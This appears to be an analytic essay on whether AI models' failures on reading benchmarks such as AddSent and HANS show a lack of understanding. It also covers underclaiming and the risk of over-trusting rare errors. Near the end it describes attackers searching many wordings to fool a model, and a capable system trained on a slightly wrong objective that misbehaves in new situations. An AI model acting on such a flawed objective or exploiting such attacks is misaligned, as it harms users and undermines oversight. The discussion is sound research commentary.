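1. A model scores well on an ordinary reading test.
2. Researchers block a suspected shortcut, and the score collapses.
3. The model was therefore using the shortcut instead of reading.
4. A reader who understood the text would not fail like this.
5. So the model does not understand the text.

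Some writers extend the conclusion from the tested models to every model built by the same method. The psychologist Gary Marcus came close to doing so in *Deep Learning* (2018), where he listed ten limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He used Jia and Liang's experiment to support three of them. He took the fall from 75 to 36 as evidence that the patterns these networks learn are "more superficial than they initially appear", and that people often cannot fully trust their answers. He also thought the linguist Noam Chomsky would find the result unsurprising, because most networks of the time treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words, while sentences have clauses nested inside other clauses.

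HANS later provided a rough test of this explanation. SPINN received a grammatical tree with each sentence, which is roughly what Marcus thought the networks lacked, yet it rejected at most 11% of the invalid inferences under any of the three heuristics. GPT-4 receives no tree but rejected at least 92% of the invalid overlap items, so the lack of trees was probably not the main problem.

In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored higher on SQuAD than a group of people. Marcus responded on Twitter that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages, not that they understand them (quoted in The Next Web's *Reading robots aren't here to threaten your jobs*). In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis argue that the machines lacked the mental model of characters, objects and events that people build as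 they read a story and use to answer questions about it.

Marcus and Davis used a scene from a children's book in which a boy called Almanzo finds a wallet containing $1,500 and returns it to a Mr. Thompson. In November 2018 they gave the passage to a leading question-answering model and asked four questions. The model gave the right amount of money and the right owner, but it answered "counted the money" when asked what was in the wallet, and it named Mr. Thompson as the finder. They concluded that computers were still "functionally illiterate".

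They repeated many of the book's tests in August 2019. In a sentence about an electrician who works on Sundays, Google Translate had originally used the French verb for a machine that works. It now translated the sentence correctly, but made the same mistake again when they changed "electrician" to "engineer" or put the sentence in parentheses. Google could now list the current Supreme Court justices, which it had failed to do before, but for the 1980 court it highlighted John Jay, the first Chief Justice. These retests are more informative than the original examples because a famous mistake can disappear while the weakness that caused it remains.

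Marcus and Davis expected such problems to continue as long as the basic algorithm stayed the same. Today's language models are still deep networks, though they have far more pretraining than the systems of 2019. Yet eight of them correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's fresh, cue-free sentence pairs, so "functionally illiterate" is no longer a reasonable description.

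The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took the argument to a general audience in The New York Times in November 2018. Her essay, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which a journal reprinted the next year (Mitchell, 2019), grouped Jia and Liang's result with failures in speech and face recognition, and with game-playing programs that failed when someone changed the background colour. She wrote that these programs do not understand their inputs in any humanlike way, and that this makes them prone to unexpected errors. Two years later, in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2020), she made the causal claim more cautiously, writing that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits on reliability.

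The essay treats errors as evidence that a system lacks understanding, and also explains the errors by that lack. This is circular unless there is another way to tell whether a system understands. Marcus and Davis's mental model is one candidate, since it predicts which questions a system should be able to answer.

### Can a reader understand and still fail?

Failing a reading test does not by itself prove that a reader lacks understanding, because people who understand English fail them too. Crowdworkers got about a quarter of HANS wrong, and readers often misinterpret garden-path sentences. Marcus makes a small reading error in his own essay when he describes the Jeff Dean distractor as being about Dean's alleged victory in another bowl game. The sentence, which he quotes correctly in a footnote, gives only Dean's jersey number and does not mention who won.

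A failure is therefore evidence against understanding only to the extent that a competent reader would have avoided it. Let $U$ mean that a reader understands sentences of a certain kind, $\bar U$ that the reader only matches words, and $F$ that the reader fails an item. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid F)}{P(\bar U \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid U)}{P(F \mid \bar U)} \cdot \frac{P(U)}{P(\bar U)}$$

The first fraction on the right shows how much one failure should change the odds. In Amouyal and colleagues' experiment, people got about 63% of the garden-path questions wrong. If a word-matcher always fails such questions, the fraction is about 0.63, so one failure lowers the odds of understanding by only about a third. But if a competent reader confuses "The doctors visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctors" one time in twenty, the fraction is 0.05, and one failure lowers the odds twentyfold.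 BERT failed every such item in the original HANS experiment, which is strong evidence that the trained model was not using word order to judge these pairs.

In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. He complains that critics examine the machine's score closely but hardly question the human score beside it. The human score on HANS is a mild example, since it leaves out 105 of the 200 crowdworkers for carelessness.

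To describe such slips, cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a creature knows, from *performance*, what it does when using that knowledge. A fluent speaker who knows the grammar may still lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because memory is limited. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

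His examples from psychology show that allowing for such limits can suggest either that an ability is present or that it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they seem to expect things to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

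Firestone recommends similar adjustments for machines. For example, image networks confidently gave labels such as "crossword puzzle" to patterns that look meaningless to people, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such lists, the participants picked the network's label more often than chance.

The SQuAD systems of 2017 had a similar limit, because they had to return a span of text even when none fitted well. That limit does not explain their failures on AddSent, where the correct span was still in the paragraph. The test format may explain more of GPT-4's errors on HANS, since the model's scores differed widely between two studies that used different questions and answer options.

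A model may also have an ability that its training never required it to use. Many image networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Firestone describes an experiment in which such networks began to classify by shape after researchers trained them on pictures where texture no longer predicted the object. Something similar happened when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-like pairs, which brought out information it already had about words like "probably". But the same retraining also gave BERT a new bad rule for passive sentences, so better scores after retraining do not always reveal a hidden ability.

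Some failures remain after all these adjustments. Firestone cites an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple visual problems. All nine were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were plain and there were only two possible answers, so the format could not explain the failure. Even here, Firestone limits the conclusion to networks of that design.

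The reading results support similarly narrow conclusions about particular trained models. They don't show a limit of deep networks in general, because some later models have got past these traps.

A model's use of a shortcut also doesn't prove that it wasn't reading, because it can use a shortcut and still read. The inference model DIIN, for example, seems to have used the premise as well as the cues in SNLI's hypotheses.

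A good score can mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting an ability the model lacks. Firestone calls this "performance without competence". For example, BERT's near-human score at judging arguments vanished once Niven and Kao's mirrored items made the cue words useless. Anyone who refuses to infer a lack of understanding from one failure should be just as wary of inferring understanding from one success.

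### What counts as understanding?

Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of language researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 people who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

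Some researchers think that language models already grasp a wide range of concepts. Others think that the models cannot, because they have no experience of the world. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having been tickled. Still others think that understanding is the wrong category, because a language model is more like a library or an encyclopedia than an agent.

Scores on reading tests matter for only some of these views. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. As Bowman explains, this follows if meaning is the relation between language and something outside language. But then the argument has no implications for how well a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in text, so no score on HANS could support or refute it. Bowman complains that later papers cited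 the argument as if it were a measurement of how models behave.

The tests matter more to someone who defines understanding by what a system can do. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework in which people can vary the questions, the answers and the explanations they require. Under this approach, one can reasonably say that a model understands passives but not conditionals, and HANS can help test that claim. Whether a model understands then depends on which questions it has to answer and how well.

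Mitchell and Krakauer think that human understanding relies on concepts, especially mental models of what causes what, which let people make predictions from little data. They doubt that ordinary tests can detect such models, because very large language models can store so many correlations that they might get a near-perfect score on any test without humanlike understanding. This may be true, but no score could refute it. It is a reason to look for particular cues in tests and change them, not a finding about any model.

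Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether a model's correlations would still count as shortcuts if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding. They would not under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because a rule that keeps working through every irrelevant change is not a shortcut, even if no person would use it. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that using such correlations might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

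### Old failures cited as current ones

A conclusion that was sound for the systems of 2017 can be false when someone repeats it about later systems. Bowman calls this *underclaiming*, or making the best current systems seem less capable than they are. His main example is how later papers cited Jia and Liang. In 2020, Tal Linzen, one of the creators of HANS, cited their result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems" in general. Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers, which didn't mention that the systems in the experiment were older than BERT.

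His evidence that this mattered was a comparison of F1 scores:

| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-base (2018) | XLNet-base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

Bowman says that progress by 2019 had already cut errors in half. If errors are the points missing from 100, they fell from 61 to 31 on AddSent and from 50 to 23 on AddOneSent. This comparison overstates the progress a little because it starts from ReasoNet, which was the best of Jia and Liang's sixteen systems on ordinary SQuAD but not on AddSent. Mnemonic Reader scored about 46 on AddSent, and errors fell by about 43% from that starting point.

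Bowman also says there was no reason to expect the old failures to resemble those of current systems in size or kind. His own figures suggest otherwise for 2019, since XLNet still lost 20 points when AddSent added a distractor sentence. But he was right about the direction of change, since DeBERTa-large later scored 86.5 on AddSent. Citing the original score of 36 to describe such a model would have been badly wrong.

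The problem goes beyond one paper. Bowman took a random sample of ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. Someone who surveys the literature will therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one small set of commonsense questions, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

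This charge mostly doesn't apply to the essays by Marcus and Mitchell. Marcus published his in January 2018, when the systems Jia and Liang tested were still recent, and most of his headings include the words "thus far". Mitchell published hers in November 2018, around when BERT was released, so its example was already going out of date.

Bowman has two reasons for thinking that underclaiming harms safety work. One concerns harms that systems already cause, such as biased screening of job applicants. If a researcher says a system understands nothing, hoping to discourage companies from using it, a company that can see the system working has little reason to believe the claim. The company may then also ignore the researcher's accurate warnings about bias.

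His other reason is that society cannot prepare for abilities that experts deny. Bowman expected better language systems to disrupt medicine, law and education, and to make surveillance and disinformation more effective. He also took seriously the possibility of catastrophe from much more capable systems, though he found none of the arguments for it conclusive. These dangers grow as the technology improves, so researchers who play down progress will tend to notice them late.

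He proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He asks for this only when a model fails because, he argues, developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and to eliminate failures. An old failure is therefore more likely than an old success to be out of date.

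A critic could reply that exaggerated claims do more damage than modest ones, because they encourage people to use systems that are not ready. Bowman accepts that hype is a serious problem and does not ask anyone to tolerate it. His claim that underclaiming makes researchers lose credibility is plausible, but he cites no study of how companies respond to criticism. Marcus and Davis's retests support a better objection. The general weakness outlasted the published example, so an old failure can still help show where a new model might go wrong. But this is a reason to run the test again, as they did, and under Bowman's rule a writer could still cite the old result if its age was clear.

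### The argument about danger

The argument about danger does not depend on any view of understanding:

1. High scores can hide failures that users do not expect.
2. People who see the scores, or the fluent answers, trust the system too much.
3. They let it make decisions in which mistakes do serious harm.
4. So unreliable AI is dangerous.

The distinction between performance and competence does not affect the danger, because someone who relies on a wrong answer suffers the same harm whether or not the model could have done better with different training.

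Mitchell's 2018 essay moves from the argument about understanding to the one about danger. After describing the failures, she writes that the most dangerous thing about AI systems is that "we will trust them too much and give them too ..." without knowing their limits. Her two hypothetical examples are a self-driving car that fails to notice a pedestrian in unusual light and an airport security system that mistakes a traveller for a criminal.

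In an interview about *Rebooting AI* (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 25*), Marcus describes three ways people misjudge AI. First, they see signs of intelligence and assume there is more than there is. Users of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, for example, mistook its keyword tricks for a psychiatrist's replies. Second, they mistake progress on a small part of a problem, such as SQuAD, for progress on the whole. Third, they use systems that work most of the time for tasks where that is not enough. A bad book recommendation costs a few dollars, but a car that fails one time in ten would be a disaster.

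According to InfoQ's *Book Review Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis thought the greatest danger was that AI's potential for good would go unrealised. Neither writer put catastrophe at the centre of the argument.

The premise about trust has the least evidence in these texts. Marcus mentions a Tesla driver who came to trust his car so much that he watched a film on the road, and died when the car hit a trailer. Bowman cites work suggesting that people sometimes defer more to a machine than they would to a person making the same decision. These examples show that people can trust machines too much, but neither Marcus nor Bowman measures how trust changes as errors become rarer.

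### What happens when errors become rarer?

Progress has mainly weakened the premise about hidden failures, at least for the failures in AddSent and HANS. But the expected harm also depends on how people use a system:

$$H = N \cdot p \cdot m \cdot d$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers people act on, $p$ is the share of those answers that are wrong, $m$ is the share of wrong answers that nobody catches, and $d$ is the average damage from each uncaught wrong answer. Better models lower $p$, but they may raise the other three, because people use a good system more often, check it less and give it more important work.

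Suppose people act on a million answers a day, 5% are wrong, and users miss a tenth of the mistakes. That leaves 5,000 uncaught errors. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, but people use it ten times as much and miss half of its mistakes, there are 50,000 uncaught errors, ten times as many despite the lower error rate. These numbers are invented, and real ones could easily go the other way, so the formula only shows what someone would need to measure.

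People may stop checking for sensible reasons. If checking an answer costs $c$ and an uncaught mistake costs $L$, checking is worthwhile only when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and an uncaught mistake wastes 50. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a user should check every answer, because a one-minute check prevents an average loss of 2.5 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1%, a check prevents an average loss of only half a minute, so a sensible user stops checking. More errors then get through, but the user is still better off, losing an average of half a minute per answer instead of spending a minute on each check.

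This works well only if the user knows the error rate and suffers the consequences of the mistakes. Bowman points out that the operator of a harmful system is often not the person it harms. When a company that screens job applications wrongly rejects a good applicant, the loss $L$ is small for the company and large for the applicant, so the company will stop checking long before the applicant would want it to.

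Users are also poor at learning a low error rate from experience, simply because they see too few errors. If a model answers $n$ questions without a mistake, the highest error rate consistent with this at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 correct answers in a row, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Marcus makes this point about self-driving cars. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a million miles without an accident is very little evidence that a car is safe. By the same calculation, a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as a human driver.

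Even that calculation is reliable only if future cases resemble past ones, and a model that relies on a shortcut can fail when they don't. Users could not have predicted from BERT's accuracy on MNLI that it would fail on sentences with swapped subjects and objects.

The old failures had the advantage that people could describe them. A company that knew about AddSent could keep similar sentences out of its documents, or at least test for them. The remaining errors of current models are harder to anticipate. On NoisyBench, different models had large drops in accuracy on different tasks, and in *Humanity's First Exam* the best models' rare mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that people find easy. Someone whose work consists mostly of such questions would see more errors than the average rate suggests.

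Rare errors also give less protection against an attacker, who can search for them. If each new wording has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling a model, an attacker who can try a thousand wordings succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

AddAny already searched in this way. Mitchell's essay treats deliberate attacks as more worrying than ordinary mistakes, and this part of her warning does not depend on failures being common.

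### What the critics argue now

In her 2025 keynote, Mitchell still named shortcuts among the reasons to doubt a high score.

Gary Marcus's complaints have broadened. In 2018 he wrote that apocalyptic fears about AI still seemed like science fiction, and that his greatest fear was that researchers would spend too long on a limited method. By September 2026 he was calling for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argued that the leading companies were doing something "incredibly dangerous" and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan for the risks, though he still did not worry much about extinction.

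Marcus still calls generative AI unreliable. In November, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that studies showing poor returns on investment seemed to confirm this. He acknowledged an argument that things are improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. That is a much weaker claim than "functionally illiterate", because a model can read well and still fail to earn back what it cost.

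In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, published in October, Marcus (2026) warned of phishing, disinformation, surveillance, a wave of hacks and "cognitive surrender", which roughly means accepting a model's answers without thinking. Cognitive surrender fits the argument about misplaced trust, but the other harms do not require a model that misreads. A phishing email works better when the model that wrote it understood the victim's messages, and a hacking tool is more dangerous when irrelevant text does not distract it.

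Shortcuts could still matter in a very capable system if they affect its objective. Bowman describes the worry that training will give a system a slightly wrong version of the intended objective. The system would then behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones, much as BERT did when the words of a sentence changed places. A system that reads perfectly could have this fault, and neither AddSent nor HANS would detect it.
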